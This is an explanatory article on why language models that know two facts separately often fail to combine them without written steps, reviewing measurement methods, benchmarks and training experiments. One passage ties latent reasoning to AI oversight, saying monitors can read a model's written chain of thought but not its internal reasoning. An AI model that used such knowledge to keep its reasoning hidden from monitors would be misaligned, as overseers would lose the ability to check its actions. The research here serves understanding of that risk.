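# The gap between a language model's answers on the parts of a claim and its verdict on the whole

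## What the gap is and how it is measured

A language model is a program that learns to continue text and picks up many facts in the process. It can often state two of these facts correctly when asked about them separately, yet give a wrong answer to a question that needs both. Suppose a model correctly answers that the actress Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics. If it must say immediately which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Johansson was born, it may name another country. The question comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024). The failure described here is hypothetical, but such failures are common.

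Researchers call the shortfall the compositionality gap. It makes it hard to say what a model believes. The two separate answers imply that the United States hosted the Games in Johansson's birth year. If the model answers "Canada" when asked directly, either it already held the right view and the direct question failed to bring it out, or it had no such view until someone asked about the parts.

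A combined claim is one that can be split into simpler claims or questions, called component claims, whose answers settle whether it is true. In most of this research, saying that a model "knows" a component claim means only that it answers correctly when asked about that component alone.

### Chained claims and joined claims

The Olympics question is a chained claim, or two-hop question, because you need the answer to the first component to state the second ("which country hosted the 1984 Games?"). The unstated intermediate answer, here the year 1984, is the bridge entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, write such questions as g(f(x)), where x is Johansson, f maps a person to a birth year, and g maps a year to a host country. A model may get f(x) right, and g right when given the year, but still get g(f(x)) wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues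 (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, call answering two-hop questions the simplest case of multi-step reasoning, which partly explains why the failure puzzles people.

A joined claim states each of its parts explicitly and links them with "and" (a conjunction) or "or" (a disjunction). An example is "Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984 and the United States hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics." Research on how models represent truth relies on such claims. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), for instance, separates atomic statements, which make one claim each, from compound statements, which link atomic statements on the same topic.

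The distinction matters for decomposition, which means asking about the component claims separately and deriving the verdict on the combined claim from the answers. With a chained claim, the questioner writes the model's first answer, 1984, into the second question. The model never has to find the year and use it in a single step, so a correct final answer shows only that it can do two lookups. With a joined claim, the questioner adds no new information, because both parts are already in the original sentence. The verdict then follows from the rule for "and" (true only if both parts are true) or for "or" (true if at least one is). When a model gets both parts of a joined claim right and the whole wrong, a missing intermediate answer cannot be the reason. Evidence about either kind of claim therefore does not carry over to the other without further argument.

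### Immediate answers, written steps and shortcuts

A model's performance on chained claims depends heavily on whether it may write something before it answers. If it writes out intermediate steps first, those steps are called a chain of thought. If it combines the facts inside the network, with no written step, this is called latent reasoning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) illustrates the difference with the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" A model that may write first writes that the performer is John Lennon, and then that his spouse is Yoko Ono. The same model often fails when it must give the name immediately. Writing the step makes the task close to decomposition, because the bridge entity, John Lennon, is now in the text the model is continuing.

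Balesni and colleagues care about the contrast because people overseeing a model can read its chain of thought but not its latent reasoning. If models needed written steps even for two hops, the long reasoning behind a seriously harmful action would probably need them too, and a monitor could check those steps.

But an immediate correct answer does not prove latent reasoning, because the model may have taken a shortcut that reaches the answer without combining the facts. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may have appeared together so often in training that the model answers from the association, regardless of the question. Or it may output "United States" because that is a likely ending for any sentence that stops at "hosted in the country of". The first shortcut is a serious risk in the opening example because Johansson is American, so the selection rules of Yang and colleagues exclude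 it from their test.

### The formula, and its variants

Press and colleagues introduced the term in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, which appeared in 2022 and which some later papers cite by its 2023 conference version. As Khandelwal and Pavlick describe that work, it put two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts to OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models, which consistently failed on compositions whose separate hops they could solve. The usual measure is

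gap = 1 − (cases with both components and the combined question right) ÷ (cases with both components right).

With this division, not knowing a fact, such as when Johansson was born, does not count as failing to combine facts.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests models on 20 chains, such as the one from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answers all 20 first hops and all 20 second hops but only 12 of the combined questions, so its gap is 1 − 12/20, or 40%. With a second wording of the combined questions, it answers 14, and the gap shrinks to 30%. A typical error among the models in this test is to answer with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, which suggests an unfinished calculation more than missing knowledge.

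The formula requires case-by-case records because the same totals can produce different gaps. In the same test, Llama-3.2-1B correctly answers 19 of 20 first hops, all 20 second hops and 12 combined questions. If all 12 correct combined answers are on the 19 chains with both parts right, the gap is 37%. If one is on the chain with the wrong first hop, the gap is 42%.

Authors also use the name "compositionality gap" for different quantities. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, use it for the drop in accuracy from single-hop to multi-hop questions. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) instead measures the fraction of two-hop answers that are right when both one-hop answers are right, which is the complement of the formula above. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) uses the term "compositional failure" for cases where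 a model answers the sub-questions correctly but the two-hop question wrongly.

The size of the gap depends on the measure. Suppose a model answers 100 cases. It gets each component right in 70 cases, both components right in 50, and the combined question right in 40, including 30 of those 50. Accuracy drops from 70% to 40%, or 30 points. Cases with right parts and a wrong whole make up 20% of the total. The formula gives a gap of 1 − 30/50, or 40%. Comparing figures across papers therefore requires checking which of the three measures each paper uses.

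Yang and colleagues measure success instead of failure. Their latent composability is the share of combined questions that a model answers correctly without writing an intermediate step. They count only cases where the model knows both facts, and they remove guessable and unusable cases. To find the guessable ones, they ask the question again without the identifying detail. In the Olympics question, for example, they replace Johansson's name with "the person". If the model still gives the right answer, they discard its success on the full question. Unusable cases include those where the model wrote the bridge entity before its answer or listed several candidates.

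For immediate answers, the gap equals 1 minus latent composability when both are measured on the same cases. But filtering changes the set of cases, and the rule for guessable cases removes only correct answers. Suppose a model knows both facts in 100 cases and answers 30 of the combined questions correctly, for a raw gap of 70%. If 20 of those 30 answers were guessable, removing them leaves 10 correct answers in 80 cases, so latent composability is 12.5% and the gap rises to 87.5%. The model may have reached some of the removed answers by combining the facts, even though it could have guessed them. Filtered latent composability may therefore underestimate latent reasoning, while the unfiltered figure overestimates it.

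The filtering is justified. Yang and colleagues found that for 85% of the questions in one data set from Press and colleagues, the person and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public training corpus.

### How large a gap noisy recall produces

Shortcuts make the gap look smaller than it is, but another flaw in the measure makes it look larger. The formula counts a fact as known after one correct answer, even though the model may get the same question wrong the next time.

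A simple calculation, not taken from any study, shows how large a gap unreliable recall alone can produce. Suppose a model recalls each fact correctly 90% of the time, independently each time it is asked, and never makes an error in combining what it recalls. A two-hop question requires two recalls, so the model answers it correctly 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. This is true even if it has already answered the two separate questions correctly, because it must recall both facts again. The formula therefore gives a gap of 19%, although the model never failed to combine the facts. With recall at 95% the spurious gap is about 10%, and at 80% it is 36%.

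This spurious gap depends on the recalls being independent. If the model instead always recalls nine facts in ten and never recalls the tenth, its average recall is still 90%, but the two separate questions exclude every case with an unknown fact, so the spurious gap is zero. How much of a measured gap is noise therefore depends on whether the model recalls each fact inconsistently or never recalls some of them, and asking each question only once cannot show which.

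Yu and colleagues raise the same objection, so they asked for each fact in several paraphrases and counted it as stable only if every answer was right. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got 89.9% of these answers right, from which they estimated a chance of about 81% that two facts would both be stable. Restricting the test to stable facts lowered the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

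That correction reduces the gap, but much of it remains. Three of their models gave stable answers at almost the same rate, between 87.7% and 89.9%, so noisy recall should have affected them about equally. Yet on the shortest questions, with stable facts only, they failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the time. The samples are small (17 to 25 questions per model), but noisy recall can't easily explain such a wide spread.

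I would not lean on these figures for latent reasoning, because the prompts let the models write up to four sentences before answering.

They also ask which of two events came first. They name both events, so the model only has to find the dates, and they are therefore neither chained nor joined in the strict sense. Scoring also adds some noise. Yu and colleagues rechecked 251 failures from two companion tests and attributed 70 of them to formatting or scoring errors.

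### Why the gap matters for telling true claims from false ones

A language model can provide evidence about whether a claim is true. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to get that evidence. One is to ask the model, and the other is to train a simple classifier, called a truth probe, on the model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. The two methods sometimes disagree. With either method, a checker may have good reason to trust the model on simple claims but little reason to trust it on complicated ones. The obvious remedy is to ask only about the simple parts and use logic to work out whether the whole claim is true.

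The idea of judging a claim by its parts predates today's chatbots. Ought (2020), a research organisation, ran an experiment that divided a root claim about a text into subclaims, with quotations for and against, so that judging the whole meant judging small pieces. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) describes a version for models alone, called factored decomposition, in which the model splits a question into sub-questions, answers each in a fresh context where it cannot see the rest, and then combines the answers.

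The compositionality gap is a reason to expect this procedure to help only if the gap comes from a failure to combine. Noisy recall also causes errors when the parts are checked separately. The imaginary model with 90% recall gets both parts right in 81% of fresh attempts, which is also its success rate on the combined question, so the checker gains nothing by splitting. The chance of an error grows with the number of parts, and a model that is right 95% of the time on each of ten independent parts gets them all right only about 60% of the time. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) starts from a related hypothesis, that splitting a claim helps only when the evidence matches each sub-claim and the verdicts on the sub-claims are reliable, and can otherwise do harm.

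### Open answers and true/false verdicts

Truth detection requires verdicts, but most studies of the gap ask for a name, a year or a place instead. Yang and colleagues left comparison questions out of their test because guessing is hard to rule out when there are only two possible answers. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, by contrast, the bridge entity is one of 100,000 individuals, so a correct guess is very unlikely.

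Gap sizes on true/false questions and open questions are not directly comparable. A model that cannot combine facts at all and guesses instead shows a gap of 50% on true/false questions, but nearly 100% on open questions with thousands of possible answers.

A model can also score well above chance on joined claims without combining their parts. *Truth is Universal* (2024) builds its "and" statements so that half are true and the truth of one part carries no information about the truth of the other. If both parts are equally likely to be true, each must be true about 71% of the time. A model that judged the first part correctly and gave the same verdict on the whole, ignoring the second part, would then be right 79% of the time.

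## Tests on facts that models learned in pretraining

A language model learns most of the facts it can state during pretraining, when it learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Tests on these facts come close to ordinary use, but the same documents may also have taught the model shortcuts, as they could have for most of the celebrity questions of Press and colleagues. Yang and colleagues built a test called SOCRATES ("shortcut-free latent reasoning") to remove this problem as far as possible. The paper appeared in late 2024, and a peer-reviewed version followed in the Findings of ACL 2025, a computational linguistics venue.

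### SOCRATES

Each of the 7,232 cases in SOCRATES consists of two one-hop questions and the two-hop question that links them. To choose the cases, Yang and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion documents and dropped any case in which the first entity and the final answer appeared in the same document. They then measured the latent composability of 41 models on these cases.

The document search discards some sound cases, because two names can appear on the same long web page without any model learning to associate them. It may also keep some cases it should discard, because the companies behind the best-known models do not publish their training data. A pair's absence from 4.8 billion public documents makes a shortcut unlikely, but GPT-4o may still have seen the two names together elsewhere.

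GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a latent composability of 7.6%, but it answered 92.8% correctly when it could write out its steps first. Unreliable recall alone would lower success to 7.6% only if the model recalled each fact about 28% of the time, and writing out the steps requires the same two recalls. Unless recall is far less reliable when the model must answer immediately, most of the shortfall comes from doing both lookups inside the network.

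Latent composability varied greatly with the type of bridge entity. The best models reached above 80% when the bridge was a country, but the best figure was about 6% when it was a year. SOCRATES contains 6,975 cases with a year as the bridge, 166 with a country, and 91 with any other type. Year cases therefore make up 96% of the test, so the average mostly reflects performance on them.

The average score depends heavily on the sizes of the two groups. A model that scores 80% on the country cases and 6% on the year cases averages about 8% overall. The same model would score 43% if the two groups counted equally, and 78% if their sizes were swapped. This calculation ignores the cases that drop out for each model because it lacks a fact or can guess the answer. "GPT-4o combines facts 7.6% of the time" is therefore a correct report of the test but a poor summary of what GPT-4o could do.

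The filter probably caused much of the imbalance. A university and its country's capital often appear in the same document, so few of those cases survive, whereas a person and the winner of a contest held in the person's birth year rarely appear together. The country results therefore rest on a small sample, but chance cannot explain the contrast. With 166 cases, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 points, and even with 50 cases the margin would be about 11.

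Nobody has established why countries are so much easier than years. One possible reason is that many training texts connect a place to its country and then to that country's language or currency, while few connect a person to an unrelated event through a birth year. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* offers some support from controlled training, in which models mostly failed to combine facts about people who were left out of the combined examples, even though the models had learned both facts.

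Yang and colleagues also searched the models' internal computations for the bridge entity. They found it represented more often for types of question with higher latent composability. This is consistent with models answering country questions by finding the country first, though a correlation across question types cannot prove it. Their last analysis used OLMo, an open model whose developers publish snapshots from successive stages of training. They found that latent two-hop reasoning emerged during pretraining, so at least some of the ability comes from ordinary text prediction rather than the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

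### Khandelwal and Pavlick's measurements

Khandelwal and Pavlick found much smaller gaps with a different kind of test. Their prompt gives ten examples of an input and its output, then a new input, without stating the task. In one task, each input is a book title and the output is the author's birth year. For example, *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* is followed by 1971, the year John Boyne was born. The model must work out from the examples that the years are birth years and not publication years.

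They wrote 18 tasks of this kind, ranging from facts about companies to arithmetic and spelling words backwards. For the full set, they focused on the three-billion-parameter Llama 3, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. (Parameters are a network's adjustable numbers, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) Depending on the task, this model failed on 20% to 100% of the combined questions whose components it had answered correctly. Across tasks, how often it answered the components correctly had no correlation with how often it also solved the combination.

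For the comparison between models they used four tasks with 100 examples each:

- from a word to its antonym, and then into Spanish
- add 100 to a number, then double it
- from a park to its country, and then to the capital
- from a book to its author, and then to the birth year

Only the last two tasks concern encyclopaedic facts. The gaps below are calculated with the usual formula, except that when a task could also be done in the other order, the model had to get the steps in that order right too.

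| Model | Year of release | Reasons in writing first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 2024 | no | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion, instruction-tuned | 2024 | no | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 2025 | no | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 2025 | no | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | no | 49% |
| o4-mini | 2025 | yes | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | no | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | yes | 31% |

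The figures for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 do not measure latent reasoning, because both are reasoning models, which produce a chain of thought before the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick allowed them 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for it. They decline to say what caused o4-mini's improvement over GPT-4o, because OpenAI discloses little about either model and both can use external tools.

### Why the same model shows a gap of 49% and a gap of 92%

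A latent composability of 7.6% corresponds to a gap of 92.4%, almost twice the 49% that Khandelwal and Pavlick measured. Both tests used GPT-4o, so the difference must come from the questions and how they were asked.

The mix of tasks probably explains much of the difference. None of the four tasks has a year as its bridge, and the bridge in the park task is a country, the type that models handled best in SOCRATES. Half of the examples test arithmetic or vocabulary and require no encyclopaedic knowledge.

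Control of shortcuts affects the results in the same direction. Khandelwal and Pavlick left out parks that lie in their country's capital, but they did not search for documents that contain both the input and the answer. A model that recognises Mount Rainier National Park as American can offer Washington, D.C. as a likely guess. The full set of 18 tasks also includes the Toyota Alphard, whose maker, Toyota, has its headquarters in the city of Toyota, so a model that stops at the bridge, the maker's name, still gives the right answer. When they studied the model's internals, they also found many correct answers with no detectable trace of the bridge, as would be expected if the model had memorised a direct link from input to answer.

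The choice of questions can affect the gap much more than the choice of model. On the familiar chains in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from 2025, had a gap less than half the size of GPT-4o's on SOCRATES, although GPT-4o is far more capable.

The worked examples cut both ways. They show the model what sort of answer to give, which SOCRATES does not do in the same way when it presents a sentence to complete. But they also add a puzzle, because the model has to infer two linked operations from ten pairs. When Khandelwal and Pavlick put a short instruction in front of the examples, such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap fell more steeply as models grew, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it. Some of the original gap was therefore a failure to recognise the task. This may also be why o4-mini still failed in 18%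 of cases with room to reason, when GPT-4o's written steps left it short in only about 7% of cases on SOCRATES. (Khandelwal and Pavlick could not run the instructed version on OpenAI's models, whose outputs were harder to constrain.)

Any help GPT-4o got from shortcuts lowered the 49% estimate of how often it failed to combine facts latently, and any misreading of the task raised it. The 92.4% figure is far better protected against shortcuts, but it covers only questions whose intermediate answer is a year.

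### What a larger model changes

Within a family of models, the gap shrinks with size. It fell by 33 points from the smallest Llama 3 to the largest and by 25 points across OLMo 2. The gap shrank less with each increase in size, and it did not shrink between the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. That last comparison is weaker evidence because only the larger model had gone through instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The gap also fell more steeply with size when the prompt included instructions, which is another reason not to treat the levelling-off as a fixed limit.

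*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) summarizes earlier research similarly. It reports that scale alone does not close the gap and that the difficulty is mainly in the second hop. As models grow, they show stronger signs of having found the bridge entity, but their performance on the second hop hardly changes. On this account, a larger model more often gets to "1984" but does not get to the host of the 1984 Games much more often.

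Training can narrow the gap considerably without changing the model's size. Yu and colleagues took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and trained it by reinforcement learning (which rewards correct answers) on questions about the order of events. On questions that required four facts, its failure rate fell by 45 to 62 percentage points, while the share of facts it could state reliably changed by only 1 to 3 points. The improvement carried over only weakly to question lengths it had not trained on. The prompts let the model write a few sentences before answering, so the result concerns combining facts in general, not latent reasoning in particular. Still, developers change the training as well as the size from one model to the next, so size may not explain every improvement.

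### Models from 2025 and 2026

All the figures for latent reasoning so far come from models released by the spring of 2025. The evidence on later frontier models is informal, mainly posts by individual researchers without peer review, but the changes they report are large.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, avoided shortcuts by linking facts that nobody would have a reason to link. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model must recall that the atomic number is 37, add it to get 1937, and name that year's laureate without writing anything first. Greenblatt chose the question types so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

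He also tested filler tokens, which are text with no relevant content, by placing the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer. The filler adds no useful information, but the network computes something at every token, so the model gets more computation before it answers. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* notes that models from before 2024 did not benefit from such text.

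| Model | Released | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, best setting | Three hops, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 17% | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 46% | 60% | 34% |

Opus 4 and Gemini performed best in the setting with filler. Every model tested scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

These figures are accuracies, not gaps, so a missing fact lowers a model's score. That should make little difference for recent models. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the combined questions when it could reason in writing. GPT-4 may have lacked more of the facts. If so, its 9.7% understates its ability to combine the ones it had.

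The Gemini figures are less certain because Google does not let users turn off that model's reasoning. To work around this, Greenblatt wrote the start of each answer himself and counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. He estimates a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the score. The near-chance result on four-hop questions is some evidence against this, because hidden reasoning should have let the model answer those too.

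Many of Greenblatt's questions have a year or another number as an intermediate answer, as the SOCRATES year cases do. GPT-4's score of 9.7% is close to the 6% that the best models scored on those SOCRATES cases. The later models do far better, which suggests that the weakness with years in 2024 was not permanent. The two tests use different prompts and facts, so only the scores within Greenblatt's table can be compared directly.

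Opus 4.5 did worse on these questions than Opus 4, even though it was released six months later. Scores also depended on the choice of facts. When Greenblatt kept only facts that he expected to be prominent, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

A companion test isolates the step where models fail. Greenblatt asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Euler died. In 2023 a forecaster, Leo Gao, doubted that models would soon answer this question without written steps, but Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. On a full set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 89.0%. When Greenblatt then asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the sum, Opus 4.5's score fell to 7.3% and Gemini's to 36.0%.

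These models can easily name an element from its number when that is the only task, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the fall. (Unlike the sums, the element questions did not use atomic numbers as starting facts, but Greenblatt found no sign that other facts were much harder.) In a sum, the question names both facts, so the network can look them up at the same time. The element question adds a lookup that cannot begin until the sum is ready. Joined and chained claims differ in a similar way, which gives some reason to expect smaller gaps on joined claims, although adding two numbers is not the same operation as judging whether two statements are both true.

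The delay seems to matter most when the model has to recall the facts from memory. Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the problem several times. Opus 4.5 then answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly, and more than 75% of four-hop ones, without writing out any steps. With tables, each hop requires only finding a matching entry. Yu and colleagues got the opposite result with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They put invented facts about family ties, positions and numbers in the prompt. In the 36 cases where the model answered every sub-question correctly, it got 88.9% of the full questions wrong. They conclude that assembling the facts is the bottleneck. That may well be true for a small model on tasks that need some interpretation, but Greenblatt's result shows that it isn't true for every model and task.

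GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, appears to go further. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of the answers. One series of prompts asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of an inventor, where the inventor is the one who gave his name to an airport. The versions differ in how they lead to the city that the airport serves:

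| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Names it as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can handle roughly four or five hops, some of them through fairly obscure facts, while Sol can handle two or three. He calls the study unsystematic. He wrote the questions himself and chose the most instructive ones to show. The accuracies don't account for guessing or for whether the models knew the parts, and measuring the gap requires controlling for both. But the questions are new, so the models probably hadn't memorised the answers, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24.

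It is unclear whether Astra's advantage comes from size. Models of this kind are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary transformer, each layer acts once per token, so if the model finds the bridge entity late in the stack, few layers remain for the second lookup. A looped transformer sends its results through some of the layers again. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers press claims that Astra has this design. Subramani thinks looping is a likely cause of the advantage, because it gives the model several chances to retrieve a fact from the early layers. He says OpenAI attributes the change to the model being more intelligent, not to recurrence, and he doesn't consider greater intelligence an explanation.

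*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports a separate test that fits his suspicion. The test uses long chains of simple arithmetic, where each line updates a variable and the model must give the final value immediately. At a 50% success rate, Astra could handle chains about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model could. The task needs no knowledge of the world, so better recall of facts cannot explain the result.

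Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, is more reserved. He says the press may have misunderstood the technique, and that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, just as a larger model does. If he is right, latent reasoning depends on how much hidden computation a model can do before it answers, rather than on its number of parameters. More layers or loops let a model carry out more steps in sequence. Filler tokens add only parallel computation, because each token still passes through the same number of layers and the fixed text feeds none of the network's output back into it. In Greenblatt's tests, though, that was enough to help.

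## Experiments that teach models new facts

Invented facts can rule out shortcuts that even the filtering behind SOCRATES could not. Suppose a researcher invents two people, Russ and Hay, and writes that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a place called Showing. No earlier document connects Russ to Showing. If a model learns the two facts separately and then names Showing when asked where Russ's spouse was born, it must have combined the facts rather than memorised the answer.

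Inventing facts also lets the researcher control how often each fact appears in training, how many wordings it appears in, and whether any training examples combine it with another fact.

### Invented couples and their birthplaces

Russ and Hay come from a paper by Balesni and colleagues that first appeared in 2024. Its current version, from 2025, reports four experiments. For the first, the researchers generated 693 chains, each consisting of a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. They then fine-tuned four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on these facts, meaning they continued the models' training on a small set of new texts.

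For 450 of the chains, the training texts included the two single questions and the combined question, which was answered both with and without a chain of thought. For the other 243, they included only the two single questions. The models were thus trained to combine facts on the 450 chains and tested on whether they could also do so on the 243. With 30 wordings of each question and answer, the training set had 68,580 question-answer pairs.

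All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the held-out combined questions when they could write the spouse's name first. GPT-4o did worse on these than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because of how OpenAI's fine-tuning service works. When the models had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, which is close to zero with so many possible cities.

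Noisy recall can't explain a gap of nearly 100% in models that recall each fact nearly every time. The models probably hadn't just learned the single answers by rote, even though the test of single facts reused questions from the training set. They could also answer new combined questions when they wrote out the steps, which required using both facts in a context they had not seen before.

A model that answers wrongly may still have partial knowledge, because the correct city could be its second choice. Balesni and colleagues tested for this in the two open models by measuring the loss, which is high when a model gives the correct text little probability. Throughout training, the loss on the correct cities was almost the same as the loss on cities shuffled at random among the questions. When asked where Russ's spouse was born, for example, the models gave the correct city, Showing, about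 as much probability as a city from another question. As far as their outputs show, the models did not favor the correct answer even weakly until they wrote down the answer to the first part. Decomposing the claim would here produce a verdict that the model did not already have.

When Balesni and colleagues removed the written chains of thought, or all the combined questions, from the training texts, Llama became worse at reasoning in writing, but its immediate answers stayed at chance.

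### Two failed repairs

The model may fail because it stores the two facts in the wrong order across its layers. If it stores Russ's marriage in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it finds Hay too late to look up where Hay was born. Balesni and colleagues point out that this alone could not produce near-zero accuracy. If facts were stored in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and the model would answer about half of the questions correctly.

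They tested the idea anyway. They trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama's 32 layers on the marriages, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, and then all the layers on the combined questions. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

Their other fix added a term to the training objective to encourage the network to identify the spouse internally. The term pushed the layer 10 activations at the last word of the phrase describing the spouse towards a representation of the spouse's name. The network learned to do this for the questions it trained on, but not for the held-out ones.

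This second result is limited because the network never learned to find the spouse in new questions. The experiment therefore could not test whether finding the spouse would have been enough to answer them. Balesni and colleagues also note that their training objective did not reward the network for using the spouse in a further lookup.

### Facts that share a document or a prompt

In the third experiment, every training document that stated a marriage also stated the spouse's birthplace, in that order. Llama could now answer some of the held-out combined questions immediately. Inserting sentences about the couple's heights and climbing trips between the two facts reduced accuracy only a little. Inserting facts about other couples reduced it more, and with ten other couples it fell to chance, although the loss was still slightly lower for the right cities.

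Balesni and colleagues count this as latent reasoning, but their explanation of the result gives a reason to doubt that. If Russ and Showing always appear in the same document, training makes "Russ" a direct clue to "Showing", and the model can answer without going through Hay. Yang and colleagues removed such cases from SOCRATES. Inventing the facts rules out shortcuts from earlier training, but the experimenter can still introduce new ones through the training texts.

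The other half of the experiment avoids this problem. Balesni and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning and put the facts about 11 couples into the prompt in random order, then asked about one of the couples. Llama again answered some questions correctly. It could not have learned a link between Russ and Showing in advance. It also did not have to recall either fact, because a transformer's attention mechanism lets it draw on earlier tokens, and both facts were in the prompt. Picking one of the 11 listed cities at random would be right 9% of the time, so that is the score to beat here.

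### One invented fact and one real fact

The fourth experiment gives the best evidence that a language model can combine separately learned facts. Balesni and colleagues wrote 17 small data sets, each linking about 20 fictional people to real things. One statement is that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these statements alone, then asked who created Nadia's favourite language or when it first came out. The answers depend on facts about Scala that Llama had learned in pretraining.

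Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Averaged over 63 types of question, it answered about 20% of the combined questions immediately and correctly. Shortcuts learned in pretraining cannot explain these correct answers, because Nadia is an invented person.

The 20% figure counts cases where Llama could not recall the real fact as failures. If every success came from a case where it could, Llama combined the two facts in about 0.20 ÷ 0.65 = 31% of the cases where it could recall both, a gap of 69%. The estimate is rough because accuracy varied greatly between types of question. Lucky guesses may also have raised the score for questions with few plausible answers, such as the country of a city. But guessing cannot explain the whole result, because the correct answers received clearly more probability than the same answers shuffled among the people.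 A model that always gave higher probability to common answers would show no such difference.

### The bridge as an output and as an input

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the models fail on fully invented chains because they learn the bridge entity in two separate roles. From "Russ's spouse is Hay", the network learns to form an internal state that makes "Hay" likely as the next word. From "Hay was born in Showing", it learns what to do after reading "Hay". Nothing in this training makes the state that leads to writing the name resemble the state that results from reading it. But to answer the combined question directly, the network has to use the first state in place of the second. Writing the name solves the problem because the model then reads its own output.

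This explanation accounts for the failure with Russ and Hay, but not for the success with Nadia and Scala. "Scala" is also an output when the model learns about Nadia, yet the model can often go on to use what it knows about Scala. Balesni and colleagues consider whether fine-tuning stores facts in a different form from pretraining, but object that this should also prevent a model from combining one fact of each kind. They leave the question unresolved. Preliminary tests ruled out the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases as explanations.

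Two other differences may matter. Hay occurs in only two facts, while Scala occurs in many pretraining texts, both as the answer to questions and as the subject of further statements, which may have given the network a single representation of Scala that works in both roles. Balesni and colleagues also kept each name to a single token by using ordinary words such as "Hay", "Just" and "Showing", which the models had already learned with other meanings. Their experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

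### Practised and unpractised facts

Training a network from scratch lets researchers study it more closely, because they control all of its training data. Much of this work follows the design of *Grokked Transformers Are Implicit Reasoners* by Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024). They trained small transformers on artificial facts until they observed grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, begins to answer new ones correctly.

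The networks learned to combine facts in this way, but Balesni and colleagues describe the ability as brittle because it did not extend to facts the networks had never combined in training. The ability also required unusual data. According to Zhang and colleagues, grokking appeared only when the training set contained more than about 5.4 combined questions for each individual fact. They cite a ratio of about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions about real facts.

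Zhang and colleagues used the same design to find out which combinations fail. Their artificial world has 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, 40,000 in all. A small eight-layer transformer learned every fact individually. The 273,600 combined training questions drew only on 95% of the facts (the "practised" facts) and never on the other 5% (the "unpractised" facts). The researchers then tested the transformer on combined questions it had not seen.

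| First fact | Second fact | Standard transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
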